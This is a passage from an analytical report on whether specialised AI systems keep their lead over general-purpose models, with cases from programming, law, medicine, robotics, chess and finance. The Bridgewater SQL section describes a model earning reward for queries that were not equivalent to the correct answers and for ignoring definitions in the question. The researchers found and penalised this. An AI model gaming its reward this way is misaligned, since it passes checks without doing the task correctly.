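The last row shows o3, OpenAI's next general model, which used none of the procedure. For each 2024 IOI problem, OpenAI generated 1,024 programs with o3 and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. The submissions scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program that was sure to be right and compare its outputs with those of the fast program it meant to submit. The engineers had designed a similar check by hand.

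This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning strategies rather than designing them, because o3 also had much more training. A fairer test would have given o3 the same procedure as o1-ioi. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit 10,000 programs per problem instead of 50, it scored 362.14, just enough for gold. This suggests that o1-ioi could already write good enough programs, and that much of its weakness was in selecting them.

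The hand-designed procedure is still used to help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method: generating many candidate solutions, grouping and ranking them, and submitting them in rotation. With it, gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI, which several companies had already claimed for their proprietary models. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also specialises the models themselves, using a curated collection of problems, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on programs that a computer can run and mark.

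Contest problems are short and precisely stated, unlike most programming. But by late 2026 general-purpose models also work as coding agents that edit files and run tests by themselves, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Finance and translation

Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT in March 2023. About half of its training text was financial, and it beat the general models of similar size that Bloomberg compared it with on financial tests. By May, researchers had found that GPT-4, with no special training in finance, did better on several of the same public tests, including judging the sentiment of financial news and answering questions about company reports. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg's announcement, so BloombergGPT never really had a lead over the best general model.

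Google built the transformer for translation, and for decades only purpose-built systems could translate. The annual WMT conference runs the field's best-known translation contest. In 2024, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, in the top group for nine of the eleven language pairs.

### Law

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, used to have its own fine-tuned legal model. By mid-2025, according to Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*, general reasoning models were outperforming it on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own test. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* names four of them, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Harvey dropped its model and started sending each task to whichever outside model suited the task.

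In 2026 Harvey tried again with Fireworks, a company that trains and runs open models. They used the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), 1,250 tasks that Harvey had written. Each task gives the system an instruction from an imaginary law partner and a folder of client documents, and asks for a finished piece of work. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and a system passes a task only if it meets all of them, because a report that finds eight of the ten risks in a deal is not much use to the client.

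Fireworks had Kimi K2.6, an inexpensive Chinese model, attempt LAB tasks, then fine-tuned it on the attempts that met the criteria. On a sample of 100 tasks, the number it passed rose from 11 to 15, while the cost of running all 100 rose only from $75 to $84. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 14, which is too close to show which model was better, but it cost $954, about eleven times as much as the fine-tuned model.

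When the tuned Kimi was announced as equal to the frontier, a newer frontier model was already available. Harvey (2026) had added Claude Opus 4.8 to its product on 28 May and reported that it passed 10.4 percent of LAB, against 7.1 percent for Opus 4.7. Those figures aren't comparable with results from the 100-task sample, on which Opus 4.7 had passed 14 tasks. If Opus 4.8 improved by the same proportion there, it would pass about 20, five more than the tuned Kimi. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a Financial Times column in Arabic translation, point out that the new Opus appeared days before the Kimi results, and that specialised models said to match the frontier have usually matched its previous generation. They still think the savings are real and would be enough for many businesses.

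In August Harvey followed with a more ambitious model, Tenet. It trained Tenet from the newer Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 legal tasks, using roughly 150 processors for two months. Harvey reports that Tenet passed almost twice as many unseen LAB tasks as plain K3, a gain of nine percentage points. Tenet ranked second among the models Harvey compared, and first on a version of the test about contracts. It also improved on two legal tests from other companies that were not used in its training, so its gains were not limited to Harvey's own benchmark.

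Better base models may have helped even more than the legal training. Kimi's developer reports that untuned K3 passed 26.7 percent of tasks on another version of LAB, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while K2.6 passed none. A developer who kept a tuned K2.6 would probably have done worse than one who switched to K3.

General-purpose models have improved again since August. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a revised version of the test that the company ran afresh in November, puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.08 percent and plain K3 at 12.92 percent. It does not list Tenet. If Tenet kept its nine-point advantage over K3, it would score about 22 percent, behind five general-purpose models. Meta's Muse Ember came second with 25 percent, at a cost of 12 cents per task. The tuned Kimi cost 84 cents per task in the spring, so specialised systems may lose even their price advantage,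 although the two tests measured cost under different conditions.

Frontier models scored differently on the same tasks, which makes it hard to treat them as a single competitor. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general-purpose models, passed only 5 percent of the tasks, while Gemini 4 Argon passed just over a quarter. Scores were this low partly because a model had to meet every criterion to pass a task. Gemini failed most tasks even though it met 96 percent of the individual criteria.

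### Medicine

In 2023, specialised models were ahead in at least one part of medicine. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models with 345 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), trained on clinical notes, beat much larger general models that were given only instructions and examples in the prompt.

The best-known recent comparison, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested newer systems and reached the opposite result. It compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two AI tools that many doctors use. Nature Medicine published the study in June 2026, and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4 percent, OpenEvidence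 89.6 and UpToDate 88.4. The gap was much wider on open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0 percent, Gemini 79.3, Claude 77.0, and the two clinical tools just above 60. The general models also did better on real questions from doctors. On those questions, the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

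In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's reviewers wrote that the design had "fundamental flaws", but accepted that general models might well score highly on standard tests. A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), then found the reverse. In it, 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had produced which. OpenEvidence did best on all five qualities they judged. For accuracy, the share of comparisons it won was 24.7 percentage points larger than the share it lost. The difference was about −2 points for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and −21 for GPT-5.5.

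Each side won on questions from its own users. Feng and colleagues drew their main set from questions doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and they note that the real questions in the earlier study came from a hospital-style enterprise version of ChatGPT. Doctors may well ask the two systems different kinds of question. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, OpenEvidence still won on accuracy, but its margin fell to 14.1 points.

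There are other reasons for caution about the second study. OpenEvidence sent out the survey, and only 1.2 percent of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed it. About half of the graders already had accounts with the company, and the margin was smaller among those who didn't. GPT-5.5 may also have done poorly partly because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83 percent of its comparisons, and the graders tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. The earlier study had only 12 graders, all doctors from one institution, and they scored each answer separately on a fixed scale.

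Vishwanath and colleagues have the better evidence about how the tools perform on exams, while Feng and colleagues have the better evidence about which answers specialists prefer to read. Neither group shows which kind of tool is better for patients. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, found little independent evidence that either kind improves patients' health.

These product comparisons mix the effect of specialised training with the effect of a newer base model, but tests of models that anyone can tune can separate the two. *Medmarks* (2026) compares medical models with their general-purpose base models and finds that medical training helps on most of its datasets. But Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model, beat one of the medical models by 0.559 to 0.552 on one of the two test sets, and lost to it by 0.413 to 0.476 on the other. *Medmarks* left out many other medical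 models because both they and their base models were badly out of date.

Medical training hasn't been enough to make up for large differences in size. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on recent medical cases, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 percent, higher than every specialised model. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9 percent, close to the 6.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that *LiveMedBench* treats as considerably larger.

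### Robots

Until the autumn of 2026, specialised systems seemed likely to keep their lead in robot control. The usual approach is to train a network, called a "policy", on recordings of robots at work so that it can turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and that the frontier models of the time could not control a humanoid without such a policy to produce the movements.

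By September a general model was winning some of the direct comparisons. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, sending commands to simulated robots, with π0.5, a widely used policy. The third column below gives results for the two combined, with Astra reviewing the policy's proposed movements and correcting some of them.

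| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks from RoboLab, mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm (success rate) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Ten tasks with many-fingered hands (average score out of 100) | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |

The specialist policy had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task with hands but had no training data for the RoboLab tasks. Astra had to work out both kinds from what it saw. This largely fits the argument about scarce data, since the specialist won only where it had plenty of practice at the exact task. The tasks with hands also required more delicate contact. Astra could tell where a mug should go but often pushed an object away as it closed the fingers. It was even worse at moving a whole body over obstacles, and never reached the goal in five attempts at one course.

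Speed is an even more obvious weakness. A 30-second run over obstacles needed 250 calls to the model, each taking about 40 seconds, so the simulator had to pause for nearly three hours in total, which a real robot can't do when it is losing its balance.

Newer models have done better. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and gave them ten household and industrial tasks. Each model could practise a task five times and keep the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But across 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.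 The study compares language models with each other, so by itself it doesn't show that they have overtaken specialised systems.

General-purpose language models have overtaken dedicated robot policies in rankings that include both. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into one index, in which GPT-6 Astra rates above every policy released before it. By 23 November, newer language models held the top two places. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, a language-model agent called AMP1 succeeds in 86.0 percent of trials, compared with 49.2 percent for the best model of π0.5's type.

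Real robots are harder for general-purpose models to control. On the most difficult real-robot tasks in Playground's index, the best language model completes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. *VICTR* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot and found that it planned well, but judged that robot-specific policies still have the advantage in physical execution. Demonstrations also helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, a robot-specific policy.

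### How long does a specialist's lead last?

Where the dates are clear enough to measure, specialists' leads over general-purpose models have been short.

| Task | Specialised system | General-purpose model that passed it | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models, July 2025 | One year |
| Contest programming | o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, by February 2025 | About five months |
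| Financial text | BloombergGPT, March 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | None |
| Legal work | Tuned Kimi K2.6, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Probably none |
| Robot control (Playground's index) | Dedicated policies, leading in October 2024 | GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026 | About two years |

Specialised systems that were themselves language models kept their lead over general-purpose models for the shortest time. Robot policies kept theirs longer because they had many hours of recorded movement to learn from, which general models lacked.

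The developer of a specialised model can respond by tuning the next base model, as Harvey did when it moved from K2.6 to K3. If tuning reliably adds a few points to any model, a developer who repeats it on the best model available could stay slightly ahead nearly all the time. That would require access to the best model, though, and the companies that own the strongest models mostly don't release the weights. The tuning also has to be worth paying for again every few months.

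### Which tasks let general-purpose models catch up?

General models caught up fastest where the work consists of text or code and most of the relevant knowledge is public. A model pre-trained on court decisions, company reports and programming manuals gains less from further training in law or finance. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor expect specialised models to keep their advantage longer when they are trained on private knowledge, such as a model tuned on the judgements of staff at the investment firm Bridgewater.

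It also helps general-purpose models if a computer can check the answers. Lean can check a proof and a test suite can check a program, so a developer can have a model attempt enormous numbers of problems and reward the successes. AlphaProof, a specialised system, learned this way. Its method was no longer an advantage once developers of general models used the same kind of training at scale, with larger budgets. Answers to doctors' questions are harder to check, which may be one reason the medical results depend so much on who is grading.

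The time a task allows also matters. A large model can make up for a lack of specialised skill by thinking for longer or trying again. That works for a proof, which can take an hour, and for a programming contest, where the model can discard a thousand bad programs before submitting one. It doesn't work when the model has to react immediately, for example to catch a falling dish.

In robotics, general-purpose models may be catching up partly through specialised training. General coding skill used to predict how well a language model controlled robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra is now 382 points above that trend on Playground's index, where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a rival by ten. Playground believes that the laboratories are fine-tuning their models for robot use, though it says public results aren't yet enough to identify the cause. If it is right, specialised training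 still works, and the companies that make general models have started doing it themselves. A customer would still be replacing a separate robot policy with the same model that writes its software.

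## Where do specialised systems still win?

Specialised systems still win at predicting protein shapes, forecasting the weather, playing chess, and some office tasks where the right answer depends on one company's private judgement. They also keep part of their lead in robot control. Almost all the medical AI devices that American regulators have authorised are specialised, but authorisation only lets their makers sell them and doesn't show that general-purpose models are less accurate.

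### Data that are not language

AlphaFold's input is a protein's sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that link into a chain, which then folds up. The program first searches databases for similar proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often needs a matching change at the other. A neural network combines these clues to predict each atom's position, and gives a confidence score for each part of the chain.

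John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind reported AlphaFold 2's accuracy in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's error was 2.8 ångströms.

Later systems also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, which matters for designing drugs. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 (2024) placed the other molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position about 76 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for a conventional program that was given the protein's real structure. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, reported that its new drug-design system, which is also specialised, more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy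 on a harder test of the same kind.

Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast predicts the state of the world's atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state and its state six hours ago. It then repeats the step with its own forecast as the new present, so forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Each state consists of 227 values, such as temperature and wind speed at various heights, for about a million points around the globe. In *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with the European weather centre's main forecast, which a supercomputer calculates from the physics of the atmosphere. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 percent of 1,380 measures and took less than a minute on a single machine. Its successor GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts, beat the centre's equivalent on 97 percent of measures.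 The centre has run its own machine-learned model daily since February 2025, alongside its physics-based one.

The competing systems in these tests were all specialised too. The results therefore show how good the specialists are, but not how badly a general-purpose model would do, and researchers have little reason to test one. Each GraphCast description of the weather contains about 236 million numbers. At one word per number, a language model would have to write the equivalent of more than two thousand long novels for every six hours of weather.

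Specialised systems have a smaller advantage on tables of records, because a language model can at least process them. A bank might use a table of past borrowers, with columns for income, age and debts, to predict which new borrowers will default. The usual method, gradient-boosted trees, builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In *TabLLM* (2022), Stefan Hegselmann and colleagues turned each row into a sentence and gave it to a language model. The model did well with only a handful of labelled rows, because it had already learned something about the meaning of words like "age" and "income". With hundreds of rows, the trees generally matched or beat it. The language model was small by current standards, so the number of rows the trees need to catch up may have changed since.

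In 2025 a newer kind of specialised system, TabPFN, beat tree-based methods on small tables. Noah Hollmann and colleagues trained it on millions of artificial tables so that it could make predictions from a new one immediately. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the best earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. TabPFN is narrow in that it works only on tables, but it can handle subjects as different as borrowers, patients and aircraft parts without further training.

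### Fast search in chess

The chess engine Stockfish chooses a move by looking ahead. It examines each move, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on, then uses a small neural network to score the positions at the end of each line. A method called alpha–beta pruning lets it skip many of these lines. If a move allows the opponent to win a queen, for example, the engine can drop that move without checking whether the opponent has an even better reply. Stockfish searches millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer.

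A language model that reasons in words is far slower because it has to write out the lines of play it considers. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against chess engines of different strengths. They converted the results to the rating scale of the chess website Lichess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

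| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN, a specialised language model | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

QUEEN, the researchers' model, has about 4 billion parameters, which they estimate is roughly a thousandth as many as the frontier models have. Based on these ratings, QUEEN should score about 95 percent against Gemini and 97 percent against Sol.

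Thirty-two games give only a rough rating, and the number depends heavily on the scale. *CHSM8* (2026), which describes another chess model, rated QUEEN at 2354 after 200 games, using a version of Stockfish set to a strength of 2000 as its reference point. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish at full strength was rated 3652 in April 2026 on a list that compares chess programs with each other. That is a different scale from the one behind Gemini's 2201, so we can't subtract one rating from the other to get the size of the gap. But Stockfish would almost certainly win, since it is far stronger than any grandmaster and Gemini is well below the typical one. *Game Arena* (2026), which has language models play each other, even uses Stockfish's evaluations to find where in a game the weaker ones fall behind.

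General-purpose models have improved at chess very quickly. OpenAI's o3 was the only model tested in *LLM CHESS* (2025) that was better than the average Chess.com player. Less than a year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol played like strong club players. OpenAI and Google have since released more capable models, which might beat QUEEN. Matching Stockfish by reasoning in words would be much harder, because the model would have to make up for examining only a tiny fraction of the positions that Stockfish does.

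QUEEN is itself partly a generalist, because it combines a small general-purpose language model with the neural network from Leela, a leading chess engine. Its builders trained the connection between the two on questions about the board, then improved QUEEN in seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN explained a position and the positions that would follow the three most promising moves, another language model merged these explanations into a fuller one, and QUEEN trained on the result. The rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

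Most of the chess ability came from Leela, though. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela's network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the early version of the model fell from 1782 to 514. QUEEN was also worse than the frontier models at explaining chess ideas such as pins and forks, scoring 2.76 out of 5 against 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge. Specialised systems are still better for finding the best move, but a student may learn more from a general model.

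### Private judgement

The investment firm Bridgewater wanted software to pick out documents its investors would find worth reading. In June 2026 it published a study with Thinking Machines, a company that sells a service for training models. The study, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, describes six tasks, including judging whether a news article matters to a senior investor, judging whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and finding where the boilerplate begins in an email.

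Bridgewater's investors find these tasks easy but struggle to explain how they do them. For example, they considered a story about President Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant and one about the threat of new tariffs on China highly relevant, though both are about geopolitics and money. When the prompt only stated the task, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini were right about half the time.

Better prompts raised average accuracy to the mid-70s. Investors wrote detailed instructions and suggested splitting "relevant" articles into interesting and uninteresting ones, since news of a small company's stock-market launch is financial but of little use to a firm that bets on whole economies. Software that searches automatically for better prompts brought no further improvement. The best frontier model reached 78.2 percent, short of the 80 percent that investors wanted before they would rely on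 it. Thinking Machines says prompting fell short because a prompt can contain only what an expert manages to put into words. Training on the expert's decisions avoids this limit, because the model can pick up a pattern that nobody has described.

Outside contractors produced the first training labels, which were often wrong. Correcting them all would have taken too much of the investors' time, so the researchers trained a model on the faulty labels and tested it on the same documents. Where the model still disagreed with a label, either the case was hard or the label was wrong, and the researchers sent only those cases to the investors.

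They then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open general-purpose model, by reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each question several times, and a program scores the answers against the correct label. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
2. Each batch of training examples covers a single task, and the six tasks take turns. This worked better than mixing them in every batch.
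3. A limit on the size of each adjustment, with different limits for increases and decreases, stops a few unusual answers from having too much influence.
4. A "teacher", which is a copy of the model from earlier in training, keeps it from changing too much. Every 20 steps the current model becomes the new teacher, but only if it has just set a record on a separate set of test questions.

The fourth step changes the score of each answer $i$ to

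$$r_i = \text{reward}_i - \beta \cdot \text{avg}\left(\log p_{\text{student}} - \log p_{\text{teacher}}\right)$$

The reward depends on whether the answer is right. $p_{\text{student}}$ and $p_{\text{teacher}}$ are the probabilities that the current model and the teacher give to each word of the answer, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. An answer loses some of its reward if the current model gives it a much higher probability than the teacher does. Training then makes the answer more or less likely according to $r_i$ minus the average score of its group.

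| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B without fine-tuning | 44.8% |
| Basic reinforcement learning (step 1 only) | 73.5% |
| All four steps | 84.7% |
| All except tasks taking turns | 72.2% |
| All except the limits on adjustments | 74.6% |
| All except the teacher | 72.4% |
| All, but with the original Qwen as a permanent teacher | 81.6% |

The finished model made about 30 percent fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost 13.8 times less to run. The three main additions seem to have depended on each other, since leaving out any one of them lowered accuracy to near the level of basic training.

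The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies tested their own work and have an interest in the result. An answer also counts as correct only if it matches what Bridgewater's investors would say, so an excellent investor from another firm might score badly. This doesn't make the model less useful to Bridgewater, but it means the frontier models' low scores aren't good evidence that they understand finance poorly. The study also compares a model trained on the investors' labels with models that weren't. Qwen did worse than the frontier models before this training, so its lead came from the labels and the training, and a frontier model tuned on the same labels might do even better.

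Bridgewater reported a second result in August. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 to turn English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Language models are trained on a great deal of SQL, but the task is still hard because real databases have confusing column names and people ask ambiguous questions.

Much of the work was again correcting labels. The researchers checked 2,500 examples from BIRD, a public collection of questions with reference answers, and found errors in more than half of the answers. OpenAI's o3 helped look for errors and was usually right when it flagged one, but it found only about a quarter of those that human experts found. Training on the corrected examples alone brought Kimi to 88.55 percent on a corrected version of the test, ahead of the frontier models.

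The team then changed the reward. The usual method runs the model's query on one database and rewards the model if the result is correct. But a query that averages the prices of items instead of whole orders will give the right result if every order happens to contain one item. In a pilot run, about a third of the rewards had gone to queries that were not equivalent to the correct one, so Zhu and colleagues used a program to check for equivalence and reduced the reward for queries that failed. They also penalised the model for ignoring definitions in the question. For example, when a question defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, the model sometimes used a limit of 5 and still got the right result.

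The final model scored 91.37 percent with one attempt per question and cost 3.5 cents. When it made 16 attempts and chose the most common result, it scored 92.97 percent for 56 cents. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s and cost about seven or eight times as much. Zhu and colleagues say the model passed the human level of 92.96 percent. But people got that score on BIRD's original, uncorrected test questions, so the 0.01-point difference means very little.

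This second lead looks easier to lose than the first. Bridgewater released the corrected examples, so any developer of a general-purpose model can now train on them, but outsiders cannot train on its investors' judgement unless the firm shares it.

### Precise control

General-purpose models have overtaken many dedicated robot policies at picking up and placing objects, but narrower training still helps with long or delicate jobs. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tests this on 100 simulated household tasks, such as cooking hot dogs and sorting vegetables. Each version of their system attempted each task ten times.

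| System | Attempts that completed the task | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One policy shared by all tasks | 27.2% | 70 |
| Several policies, each trained on a subset of tasks | 40.6% | 80 |
| Several policies with a general-purpose model to diagnose failures | 45.4% | 88 |

The 13-point gain is weaker support for specialisation than its size suggests, because training on fewer tasks wasn't the only difference. The researchers used earlier tests to choose a policy and execution settings for each task, but had no alternatives to choose from for the shared policy. On the first 50 tasks, the specialised system used 25 saved versions of the policy, which together had far more capacity than the single shared one. The researchers acknowledge that the gain combines all these effects, and that nobody has yet tested specialised designs against the shared policy with equal capacity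 and computing.

The gain may also be smaller on new cases. In the contest's official hidden tests, the robot policy completed 30.95 percent of attempts without the general-purpose model and 32.05 percent with it. However, memory limits had forced the team to submit a much smaller general-purpose model than it had used in its own tests.

Broad training also helped the specialised policies. A policy trained for just 12 of the tasks succeeded 13.3 percent of the time when it started from a general model of images and text, and 39.7 percent when it started from a policy already trained on all 100 tasks. For these tasks, earlier training in robot control was much more useful than general knowledge of the world.

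The clearest benefit from very narrow training came in a test of a real robot that makes coffee. The robot sometimes failed to grasp the paper filter. When it simply tried again, it completed the step in 14 of 100 trials for placing the filter and 8 of 100 for removing it. With a small add-on of about 860,000 parameters, trained on recoveries from such failures, it completed 94 and 82 of the trials. This is a better test than the household comparison because the robot's main policy was the same with and without the add-on, though the test covers only two steps of one job.

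The same paper cites a different 42-task test in which GPT-6 Astra, without robot-specific tuning, ranked above all 40 publicly available policies, even though it is weak at precise or fast movements.

### Permission to treat patients

A company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device in the United States. The FDA keeps a public list of authorised devices that use AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the version of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions up to the end of June. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public documents for AI-related terms.

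The first entry on the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices, in 1995, was a system for rechecking cervical smears, and only 42 more devices joined it over the next two decades or so. The FDA authorised 226 in 2023, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters are for radiology. Typical products speed up scans, move urgent CT scans to the front of the queue, or detect irregular heartbeats. *Diagnostic Imaging*'s "Radiology Roundup of FDA News" (2026) lists newly cleared software from a single week in October, including a program that estimates blood flow to the heart from a CT scan and one that uses brain scans to help predict whether mild memory problems will develop into Alzheimer's disease.

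Language models are almost absent from authorised medical devices. An academic review of 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024 found no evidence of any. One reason is probably that about 97 percent of devices are authorised through a route in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, with the same intended use. That is easier to show for a program that measures blood flow than for a chatbot that will discuss any symptom, which has no obvious intended use and no existing product to compare it with. The chatbot's maker would also have to show that it is safe across an enormous range of questions.

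The rules may change. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should assess devices that use generative AI, which it said may pose risks that other AI devices don't. One proposal would let the developer of a general model give the agency confidential information about it, which the agency could use to assess devices that other companies build on the model. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to the maker of a drug capsule giving the regulator its recipe without showing it to the drug company. This would make it easier to authorise a general-purpose model for a particular job, but not necessarily for every job it can do.

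Authorisation is also weak evidence that the specialised devices work well for patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared up to December 2025. Only 34 had a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. So specialised devices are clearly ahead in authorised use, but they could keep that lead even if general-purpose models became better at reading scans.

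### Specialised in use, general in origin

Bridgewater's two models count as specialised systems because each does a narrow set of jobs. But both started as general-purpose models, as Harvey's legal models did, and the tuning depended on that. A few thousand corrected database questions could not have taught an untrained network English, let alone SQL.

"Narrow" can therefore describe either what a system learned from or what people use it for. Stockfish, AlphaFold and GraphCast are narrow in both senses, while Bridgewater's models are narrow only in use. If any system with a single job counts as narrow AI, the field is doing well, and cheap fine-tuning will probably produce many more such systems. If the term covers only systems built for one domain from the start, the remaining examples mostly work with data other than language or have to answer very fast.

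What a specialist's win shows depends on whether the specialist was built from a general model. AlphaFold beats other methods because of its designers' work and decades of laboratory data on proteins. When a tuned Kimi beats Claude at writing database queries, it does so partly because of general pre-training. That result suggests that general models need further training for some jobs, but it is poor evidence that developers should stop building them.

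## Will general systems replace narrow ones or put them to use?

General-purpose models already replace some narrow systems and use others. A chatbot that some people use instead of a translation program may call a calculator or a search engine to answer a question. This relationship could develop in four ways. In substitution, a general-purpose model does the task itself and people stop running the narrow system. In tool use, the model calls the narrow system and works with the result. In manufacture, the model writes or trains a new narrow system whenever someone needs one. In the services outcome, many limited systems together do whatever a single AGI would have done. These outcomes can coexist, and a large company may well have examples of all four.

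### One model for everything

General systems may replace narrow ones because one method keeps succeeding at very different tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists achievements since 2023 that include passing the bar exam, winning medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finding unknown flaws in software. He points out that they all come from one underlying technology, which developers keep improving. If he is right, each new model competes with legal, mathematical and security software at the same time, while the makers of each product have to keep up on their own.

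His list makes the technology look more uniform than it was, because Google DeepMind built its 2024 silver-medal systems specifically for mathematics. General-purpose models reached gold a year later, so this part of the list is an example of general systems replacing narrow ones.

General systems have replaced narrow ones most in work that consists of text or code, and have hardly begun to replace them in predicting protein structures or the weather. A general-purpose model could perhaps learn to handle those data too, as such models learned to handle images. But its developer would need a reason to pay for the training when a good specialised program already exists and the model can call it.

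### Narrow programs as tools

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, recommend exactly this for proteins. They think a language model is bad at predicting a protein's structure and should call AlphaFold. They also cite ChemCrow, a system that Andres Bran and colleagues built in 2023 by connecting GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. In one demonstration, they asked it to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent:

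1. GPT-4 picks a suitable molecule, DEET.
2. A conversion program turns the name into a line of text that describes the molecule's structure.
3. A specialised program that has learned from known chemical reactions works out how to make it.
4. GPT-4 sends the procedure to a robotic laboratory run by IBM, whose software checks it. If the software reports a problem, such as too little solvent, GPT-4 changes the procedure and sends it again.
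5. The laboratory makes the DEET.

The planning program could not have interpreted a request for an "insect repellent", so GPT-4, the general model, did that. The narrow programs handled the chemistry because GPT-4 was unreliable at planning reactions.

Proof checkers are useful to general models for a different reason, which is that they find errors the models can then correct. Suppose a model has to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes the numbers as *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*, and proposes that their sum is *c* + *c*, where *c* is *a* + *b*. Lean confirms that the two sides are equal using rules of arithmetic, and accepts the proof. If the model had proposed that *c* is *a* + *b* + 1, Lean would have rejected the proof and shown which equation failed, and the model could have tried again.

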